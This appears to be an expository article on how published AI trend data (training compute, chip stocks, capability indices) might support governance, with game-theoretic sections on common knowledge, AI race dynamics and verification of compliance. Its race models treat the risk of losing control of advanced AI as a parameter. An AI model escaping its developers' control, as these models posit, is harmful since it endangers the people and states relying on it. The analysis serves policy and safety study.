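# Public data on AI trends as a basis for governance and coordination

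## What public AI trend data is and what is claimed for it

AI trend data is regularly published measurements or estimates of the compute, cost, capability, chips or use of AI systems over time. Compute means both computing power and the amount of calculation done with it. AI developers and chipmakers publish only some of these figures. Outside researchers fill the gaps using financial reports, customs records, satellite images, building permits and their own tests.

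Many people who work on AI policy argue that such data lets lawmakers write rules, governments check one another and rivals agree on limits. Whether it can do so depends partly on what the numbers measure, and some of them are easy to confuse with one another.

### Quantities and units

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it does its task well. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 trillion trillion operations. More capable models have appeared since, so the largest run may well be one whose size only its developer knows. Frontier models are the most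 capable general-purpose models of their time. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

AI developers are spending more each year, while the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance is falling. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated that spending on training large models grew 2.4-fold a year. Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

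AI chips differ widely in computing power, so counts of them are usually converted into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

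The choice of unit can change a trend. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Measured in H100-equivalents, shipments doubled to 2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, because the newer chips are more powerful. H100-equivalents are also based on chips' on-paper specifications. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a newer measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that measure, capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold over a year in which world capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

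A country's or company's compute stock is the computing power it holds at a given date. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The breakdown of this total differs considerably depending on whether compute is counted by location, owner or user. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Five cloud companies owned around 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's use in December 2025 as 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

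A stock of chips limits how much compute can go into training. An H100 performs at most about 2×10^15 8-bit operations a second. If OpenAI's estimated fleet ran at peak speed and did nothing else, it could do the computation used to train Grok 4 in about 40 hours. Real training reaches only a fraction of peak speed, and OpenAI used roughly half its 2025 compute to serve users. Even so, the calculation shows why people who want limits on training care who holds chips.

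Capability has no natural unit. Testers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, but a benchmark tells them little once the best models solve nearly all of it. A capability index gets round this by combining a model's results on several tests into a single score. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark for its own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its simplest form the curve is:

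expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all these values jointly from all its results, so it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common by using other models whose results overlap with both. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

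That number compares the model with other models but doesn't measure how useful it is in a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Data on AI use comes from surveys, usage logs and traces that AI leaves in published work. For instance, Epoch found that 25% of mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged AI, up from 4% in April.

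### Who publishes the data

Epoch AI covers the widest range, with free databases of models, benchmark results, chip sales, data centers and company finances. The Stanford AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University that compiles figures from many sources. Its 2025 edition reported that training compute for notable models was doubling about every five months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). That rate, a little over fivefold a year, matches Epoch's estimate, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch counts the AI Index among its partners.

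METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Hours are easier for an outsider to grasp than points on Epoch AI's index. The two measures broadly agree about the recent past. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated in 2024 on both, but by 90% on Epoch's index and 40% on METR's time horizon. A single figure for "the pace of AI" therefore depends on the measure chosen.

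Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs its own tests on new models and compares the models' quality, price and speed. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results.

AI laboratories release test scores with each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, compared with 65.7% for an earlier model. A developer can choose tests on which its model does well, so Epoch also runs tests itself and uses independent leaderboards. Laboratories disclose less about their compute. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

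### How Epoch AI began

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, a group of volunteers started collecting data on hundreds of AI models in 2021 because they believed the industry had too much hype and too little rigor. Estimates of the growth in training compute differed widely at the time. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, in a 2018 post for OpenAI, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. Alex Lyzhov added seven later models in 2021 and found that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. The gap is enormous for anyone planning a rule, because doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute about 1,500-fold in three years, while doubling every two years multiplies it less than threefold.

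*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted trend lines to the logarithm of training compute for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. After that, it doubled about every six months. The researchers also found a separate group of very large models from big companies, beginning in late 2015, whose training compute started well above the main trend and doubled about every ten months. They attributed the earlier disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend.

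They acknowledged that they had sorted models into the large-scale group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cutoff, and that the slower growth within the group might be noise. The caution was sensible, because doubling every ten months is about 2.3-fold growth a year, whereas Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* later recommended four- to fivefold a year as a summary of growth for both notable and frontier models.

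After the paper's success, the volunteers founded Epoch AI. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* names Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper, as a co-founder. He went on to lead compute research at a center of RAND, the American policy institute. Epoch's model database now covers more than 3,200 systems. The organisation is funded by donations and commissions, and has worked with the UK's science and technology ministry.

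### Four functions

Epoch says it wants people, whatever their politics, to base decisions about AI on the best available evidence. Advocates of using the data in governance go further and claim it can serve four separate functions. The data could serve one of these well and another badly.

One use is setting a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a law or agreement applies extra duties or limits. Whoever sets it needs to know which models already exceed it and how soon others will. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* tries to identify every model above 10^25 FLOP. Where developers disclosed too little, it infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Model counts* projects how many models will exceed a given threshold through 2030. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a developer will cross a threshold set at ten times the compute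 of today's largest run in about 17 months.

Public data might also help governments and outsiders check whether others comply with a rule. Satellite images can reveal a data center that its owner has not announced, and trade statistics can expose illegal chip transfers. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. Checking compliance requires better data than setting a threshold does, because the party under suspicion has reason to hide things and to dispute the figures.

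Public data might also create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two governments may each have good private estimates of the other's compute stock and still not know what the other believes. That uncertainty matters in an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects restraint from the other. A published figure that each side can see the other reading might settle expectations in a way that two secret intelligence reports could not, but only if both sides accept the figure.

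The last function is to supply triggers for conditional commitments. A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a stated way if a measured condition, the trigger, is met. For example, two countries might agree to pause large training runs once any model passes a certain score on a capability index. The way the index is calculated would then have legal consequences. Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its index in September 2026 and at 169 in November. Scores shift as new results come in, and by November Epoch had also changed its statistical method. A revised estimate for a model already on the market would therefore have triggered a pause set to begin at 168.

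### The chain behind the claim

Public data can help parties coordinate only if five conditions hold in sequence: the data exists, it is accurate enough, someone with a decision to make uses it, it changes that decision, and the decision helps the parties coordinate. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to each condition.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The data exists | Inventories of what publishers cover and what companies withhold |
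| It is accurate enough | Comparisons of outside estimates with later disclosures; error ranges |
| Decision-makers use it | Citations in laws, official reports and company policies; interviews |
| It changes a decision | Drafting histories; cases in which officials chose without such data |
| The decision helps parties coordinate | Game theory, laboratory experiments, precedents such as climate agreements |

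Evidence for one link in the chain is not evidence for the next. Federal Reserve staff economists (2026) built charts of computing capacity on Epoch's data, which shows that a public body has used the data but not that the Federal Reserve decided anything differently. The charts also illustrate a gap in the first link, because the notes treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, given limited coverage and the opacity of China's computing infrastructure. The whole chain is also less likely to hold than any single link. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all five would hold about one time in three.

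Not every function needs the whole chain. A parliament that sets a threshold for companies in its own country, for example, can do without the fifth link. The accuracy needed also depends on the purpose. In most of Epoch's intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower. An error of that size barely affects the conclusion that the United States holds far more compute than China, but the same data could not be used to prove that a country had exceeded an agreed cap by 20%.

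Critics raise three recurring objections to the claim. Some argue that compute and benchmark scores are bad proxies for the danger a model poses, so rules built on them apply to the wrong models. Others fear that published figures fuel races by showing each competitor how far behind it has fallen or how narrow its lead is. The third objection is that the wrong bodies produce the data, since small nonprofits do not operate under the statistical law that governs the public agencies producing official statistics, and that usually gives those agencies the power to compel answers and a duty to keep them confidential.

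## Theory: what common knowledge adds to shared evidence

The argument that a published figure can help rivals coordinate where secret estimates can't rests on ideas from philosophy and game theory.

### Private, shared and common knowledge

A fact is private knowledge if only one party knows it, and shared (or mutual) knowledge if every party knows it. Parties can share knowledge without knowing that the others have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all know that their instructor will be late, though each may think nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, even though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

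These extra layers can change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not her own, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy guest has wiped her face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each guest then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face, concluded that the messy one was her own, and wiped it at the first ring. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have worked out that her own face was messy.

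The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). Common knowledge involves an endless list of "I know that you know", which no finite mind can hold, so Lewis looked for a few conditions that imply the whole list. Everyone must have reason to believe that some public event happened. The event must give everyone reason to believe both the fact in question and that the others have reason to believe the event happened. Everyone must also know that the others would draw the same conclusion from it. AI data could easily fail the last condition. If an American nonprofit publishes an estimate of China's compute stock and Chinese officials dismiss it as propaganda, the size of the stock is not common knowledge, even though both governments know that the estimate exists.

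The economist Robert Aumann published a mathematical definition of common knowledge in 1976. It describes each party's information by grouping together the situations that the party can't tell apart. A chain starts at the actual situation, and each step moves to a situation that some party can't distinguish from the previous one. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation such a chain can reach.

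*Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) applies the idea of common knowledge to culture and advertising. As Nyhan (2005) explains it, people's taste in cars, sneakers and beer depends partly on what others like, so sellers pay extra to advertise on popular shows, where each viewer knows that millions of others are watching. For example, Apple introduced the Macintosh during the Super Bowl, the most-watched game in American football. Advertisers might also have other reasons to pay more for large audiences, so the premium is only suggestive evidence.

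### An assurance game between two states

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's restraining. A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p ≥ 2/3. The same holds for B.

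Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but they may not reach it. If A thinks B is equally likely to restrain or race, it expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) describes the motive for not cooperating in this game, also known as the stag hunt, as fear of an uncooperative partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, greed is also a motive.

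Public evidence can reduce the fear. Suppose A starts with a probability of p = 1/2 that B is restraining, and that satellite images and chip data would expose half of all secret racing and never raise a false alarm. A year without an alarm is certain if B is restraining and has a 50% chance if B is racing, so after such a year the odds that B is restraining rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and p rises to exactly 2/3. If A had started at p = 1/4, the data would have needed to expose five-sixths of secret racing to raise p to 2/3.

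If A reaches this conclusion from secret intelligence, B doesn't learn that A has become more confident, so B may still race because it fears A. Published data on both states lets each see why the other should feel reassured.

The worse a mutual race is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence each side needs that the other will hold back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power make a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) an assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, restraint is rational for each side if the probability p that the other will hold back is at least 1/9, which supports their view that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice.

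They go further and suggest that states could establish trust just by showing each other that they are rational. That doesn't follow, because two rational states that both expect a race will race. Even full common knowledge of the payoffs leaves both racing and restraint possible. Lewis's account of a convention also requires common knowledge that the parties intend to aim for one particular outcome. An agreement between the states could supply that intention, and public data could then give each state some confidence that the other is keeping to the agreement.

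### Why private confirmation can fail

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) gives a reason to doubt that the two governments could instead reassure each other in private. Its argument also works with the payoffs above, provided that the table applies only when AI is dangerous, and that racing is otherwise better whatever the other state does. Let the chance of danger be 49%, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* for the less likely of its two situations.

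Only A learns whether AI is dangerous. If it is, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each state sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

There is a 90% chance that the first ten messages all arrive. By then both states know about the danger, and know that the other knows, through many layers. Even so, both race:

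1. If A's computer sends nothing, A knows there is no danger and races.
2. If B receives nothing, either there is no danger (51%) or A's message went missing (0.49%). B is almost sure there is no danger and races.
3. If A sends one message and hears nothing back, either the message went missing (1%) or B's reply did (0.99%). A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B received nothing and will race. The chance that B restrains is below 1/2, well short of 2/3, so A races.
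4. If B sends one confirmation and hears nothing more, it has the same doubt about A, so it races.

The same reasoning applies to any larger number of messages. In Aumann's terms, one of the states can't distinguish ten messages from nine, one can't distinguish nine from eight, and so on down to a situation with no danger. The danger therefore never becomes common knowledge.

A public announcement avoids this because both states learn of the danger at once, and neither is waiting for a last confirmation. It can work even if the states have only something close to common knowledge. If a report warns of the danger and each government that reads it is 99% sure the other has too, "restrain if you have read the report" is a stable rule, because 99% exceeds 2/3. Postrel's *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* quotes Chwe's claim that even narrowly rational people "must form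 common knowledge" to solve coordination problems. That claim is therefore too strong if taken literally.

Rubinstein's result also depends on how the messages work. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic timing and more than two players. But a single warning from A, with no confirmations, would do better than the long exchange. A would be 99% sure that the warning had arrived, and so could restrain. Automatic confirmations do harm because a missing reply gives a new reason for doubt. Real negotiators can also meet in person. And people may not reason through so many layers, which is why Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, tested versions of the game in a laboratory.

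### When racing always pays

If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A gains 1 by racing if B restrains and 2 if B races. The condition for restraint becomes 4p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. Each state would do better by racing even if it were common knowledge that AI is dangerous and that both had so far complied.

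Enforcement can change this. A penalty of 1.5 for racing cuts the payoff for racing alone to 3.5 and for a mutual race to 0.5. This restores the assurance game, in which restraint is rational only if p ≥ 1/2. A penalty above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other state does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. Governments that don't know which game they are in therefore have a reason to build enforcement, if they can afford it.

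Retaliation is a form of enforcement that does depend on data. Suppose the states choose every year whether to race, and each will race forever once it discovers that the other has raced. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until it is discovered and loses 2 a year afterwards. If a state values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, and discovery takes k years, restraint is worthwhile when δ^k ≥ 1/3. The minimum δ is 0.33 if discovery takes one year and 0.76 if it takes four. Faster public reporting could therefore make restraint worthwhile, provided the threat of retaliation is credible. The argument fails if a state can win a permanent advantage by cheating before it is discovered.

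### Which game describes AI

A state is in a prisoner's dilemma if it prefers to race even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. Whether this holds for AI depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its system, how bad that would be, and how much a safe victory is worth.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple model of two sides choosing whether to pause or build. If both pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone has a probability q of losing control, for a loss of D, and otherwise gains W. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q > W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is an assurance game whenever q exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A reader objected that the winner's gain might be as large as the loss from disaster,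 in which case the threshold would be 50%.

The post concludes that an agreement is feasible above the crossover point, at least in game theory. Just above that point, the agreement would be fragile. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning a mutual race, and that losing is as bad as winning is good. Restraint then requires p ≥ (1 − q)W/(qD). If D is nine times W, a state must be 90% sure that its rival will hold back when q is 11%, but only 44% sure when q is 20%. Credible evidence of greater danger would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even after both sides accept that they are in an assurance game.

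The gap between the rivals also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and a safe win is worth 1. With evenly matched rivals, a winner-takes-all contest, and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what capability it would take to build, the paper's formulas imply that both states race if they rate the harm of a catastrophe below about 1.6 on the same scale. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, and between those values they are in an assurance game. If one state is instead far enough ahead to win 90% of contests in which both race or both pause, then for harms between about 1 and 3.7 the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The 15% is a judgment based on expert surveys, so the exact numbers matter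 less than the pattern.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, likewise weighs the advantage of being first against the perceived risks. It concludes that incentives will favor acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms grounded in common knowledge of the global risks. But its model assumes that both countries have the same information and view of the risks from the start, so it can't show how data might bring them to agree. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

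Governments have to estimate the inputs to all of these models themselves. Trend data helps them estimate the capability gap, but the probability of losing control and the value of winning remain largely matters of judgment.

### Danger, position and compliance

Data could make three things commonly known: how dangerous AI is, where each side stands, and whether each side is keeping to an agreement.

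Knowledge of the danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but this is where trend data helps least. A rising capability index shows that models can do more, but showing that their developers would lose control of them takes evidence from safety tests and real incidents. Roussel and colleagues cite two signs that the perceived danger is growing: a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. The declaration comes closer to common knowledge than the poll does because governments signed it together and in public, though signing didn't commit them to any estimate of how large the danger is.

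Trend data is most informative about who is ahead, since compute stocks and capability scores can be compared directly. This information could strengthen or weaken restraint. Learning that the gap is large may reassure the leader but give the laggard a reason to race. In models where developers also choose how much care to take, knowing a rival's progress can make the race more dangerous.

Evidence of compliance raises p, the confidence that the other side is restraining itself, and published data can provide some of that evidence. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Large data centers partly avoid this problem because rivals can already see them from space. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or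 serving customers, so public data can support a limit on building data centers better than a limit on training. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less compute.

### When a widely quoted figure is wrong

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that public information can do harm even when everyone uses it rationally. In their model, many people each choose an action, wanting it to be close both to the true state of the world and to what others choose. Everyone sees the same public estimate, y, and each also has a private estimate, x. The best action is:

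action = (αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β)

Here α and β are the precision of the public and private estimates (one divided by the variance of their errors), and r is the weight people put on matching others. If r is 0, people weight the estimates by precision alone. If r is 3/4 and the two are equally precise, the public estimate gets 80% of the weight instead of 50%. The extra weight makes sense for each individual because the public estimate, y, is also the best guide to what others will do. But private errors tend to cancel out across many people, while an error in y pushes everyone the same way. Morris and Shin give the example of flawed British earnings data, which commentators blamed for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998.

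In this model, making the public estimate more precise does harm only if α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r). Svensson pointed out in a 2006 comment, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that the right-hand side never exceeds 1/8. Harm therefore requires the public estimate to have more than eight times the error variance of a private one, which means typical errors more than about 2.8 times as large. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on data than any private forecaster. He also showed that if public and private estimates are equally precise, people are better off with the public one than without it. Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions in a 2006 reply with the same title.

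Svensson's reassurance depends on the publisher being well informed. An AI developer knows more about its own compute than any outside estimator does, but its rivals are less likely to. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's compute use in December 2025 implies a typical error of about 16%. Publishing that figure would be harmful only if a foreign government's own estimate were accurate to within about 6%. Few governments are likely to know a rival's compute that well, so Svensson's conclusion probably still holds if the intervals are reported honestly. The model is also somewhat unfavorable to public information because it gives coordination no social value, whereas in the assurance game, moving from a mutual race to mutual restraint is worth 2 to each side.

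Morris and colleagues raise a more serious worry for AI data in their reply. The original model treats errors in private and public estimates as independent, but flawed conventional wisdom can cause errors in both. If two intelligence agencies rely on the same public database, their agreement with it does not confirm that it is correct. Morris and colleagues construct an example in which a less precise public estimate can be better than a more precise one, because its errors are independent of those in private estimates.

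An error in a widely quoted figure could also start a race. Suppose a trusted publisher wrongly reports that A has doubled its compute stock in breach of an agreement. A knows the report is false, but it also knows that B has read it. If B believes the report, its confidence in A falls below 2/3 and it prepares to race. A can foresee this, so it races too. If the data instead omits a real build-up, B restrains alone and gets a payoff of 0.

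Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because nothing guarantees that what everyone takes for granted is true. Publishers who collect their evidence separately offer some protection, since one can catch another's mistake. A correction must also be as public as the original error. If A privately convinces B that the figure was wrong, A may still not be sure that B is convinced, and the same doubt keeps the two states from coordinating in Rubinstein's game.

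## Theory: when public information makes an AI race safer or more dangerous

Accurate figures can also make a race more dangerous if rivals respond to them by taking less care. Whether rivals do this depends on how close they are to each other and how much a small lead is worth.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

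A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ is 2. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2. To see why, suppose its rival follows this rule. The rival's score is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a team with safety level s wins with probability x − s. Its expected payoff is s(x − s), which is highest when s = x/2.

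If both capabilities are public, the leader takes as much care as it can without being overtaken by a rival that takes none. Its safety level therefore equals the gap between the two capabilities, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it doesn't know its rival's capability, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If it learns that its rival's capability is only 0.2, it raises its safety level to 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. If it learns instead that its rival's capability is 0.9, it cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. Rivals that learn their capabilities are equal take no precautions.

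Averaged over all possible pairs of rivals, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. For leaders with a capability of 1 or below, the good and bad effects of publicity on safety cancel out on average. For stronger leaders, the bad effects are larger. A leader at 2 takes full precautions when it knows only its own capability, so learning its rival's capability cannot make it more careful, and makes it less careful if the rival is above 1. The risk is zero when teams don't know even their own capability, because neither expects to gain enough by cutting corners.

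Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information", but public information doesn't always increase the risk. If e and µ are both 0.5, their formulas give a risk of 78% with private information and 67% with public information. They also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, which has two states, the chance of winning is:

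chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and e here is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The race's decisiveness, m, is how reliably a small lead wins. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the earlier one.

The table applies their payoffs to two pairs of bitter rivals whose capabilities are public.

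| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Risk of disaster with capabilities of 1 and 0.2 | Risk of disaster with capabilities of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 9% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 32% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Decisiveness (m) matters most when rivals are evenly matched. At m = 2, cutting corners improves a state's chances of winning so little that neither state does it, but at m = 20 it improves them so much that both give up nine-tenths of their precautions.

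Publishing capabilities therefore has two opposite effects. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover that they are close may cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information is most dangerous only when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below it, private information is more dangerous, because weak states that can't see their rivals' capabilities continue to take risks and sometimes win by luck.

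Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it put far more money into building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer in the early, uncertain stages of a technology's development and secrecy is safer near the end.

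It is hard to say which stage AI has reached. The paper cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, a view that now looks wrong. Trend data may make the race seem more decisive, since a steady published relationship between compute and capability suggests that extra spending will reliably buy a lead. Using the previous section's model of two states choosing whether to pause, Roussel and colleagues found that moderate uncertainty about what superintelligence requires makes a pause rational in more situations. Good forecasts could remove some of that uncertainty.

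Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out in an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper that leading AI laboratories published their results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the earlier model. This is weak evidence, because customers and regulators also give laboratories reasons to invest in safety, and nobody knows how much they would have spent if their rivals had been further behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cautioned against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

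A wide gap doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A government that publishes its lead to discourage a bitter enemy could therefore increase the danger.

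### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40, and it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the buildup.

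The Cold War missile gap gives only limited support for disclosure. The race began because the United States mistakenly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Accurate information corrected that belief, but the race went on. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and most of that buildup came after it learned that it was far ahead.

The space race fits the other effect better. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite program, and his government had underestimated Soviet progress. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Each government already knew the other had a satellite program, so a public demonstration can change behavior even when officials think they know roughly where a rival stands.

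These cases can't test the model, because the researchers chose each one to illustrate a different combination of secrecy and gap. They show only that both effects are plausible.

### When transparency helps an attacker

Information about a rival can also be useful for attacking it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a deal in which one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and attack, or to build up its own forces. If any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, no deal is possible.

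They show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitored state could allow more monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The obstacle is therefore the other secrets that inspectors would see, rather than secret cheating itself.

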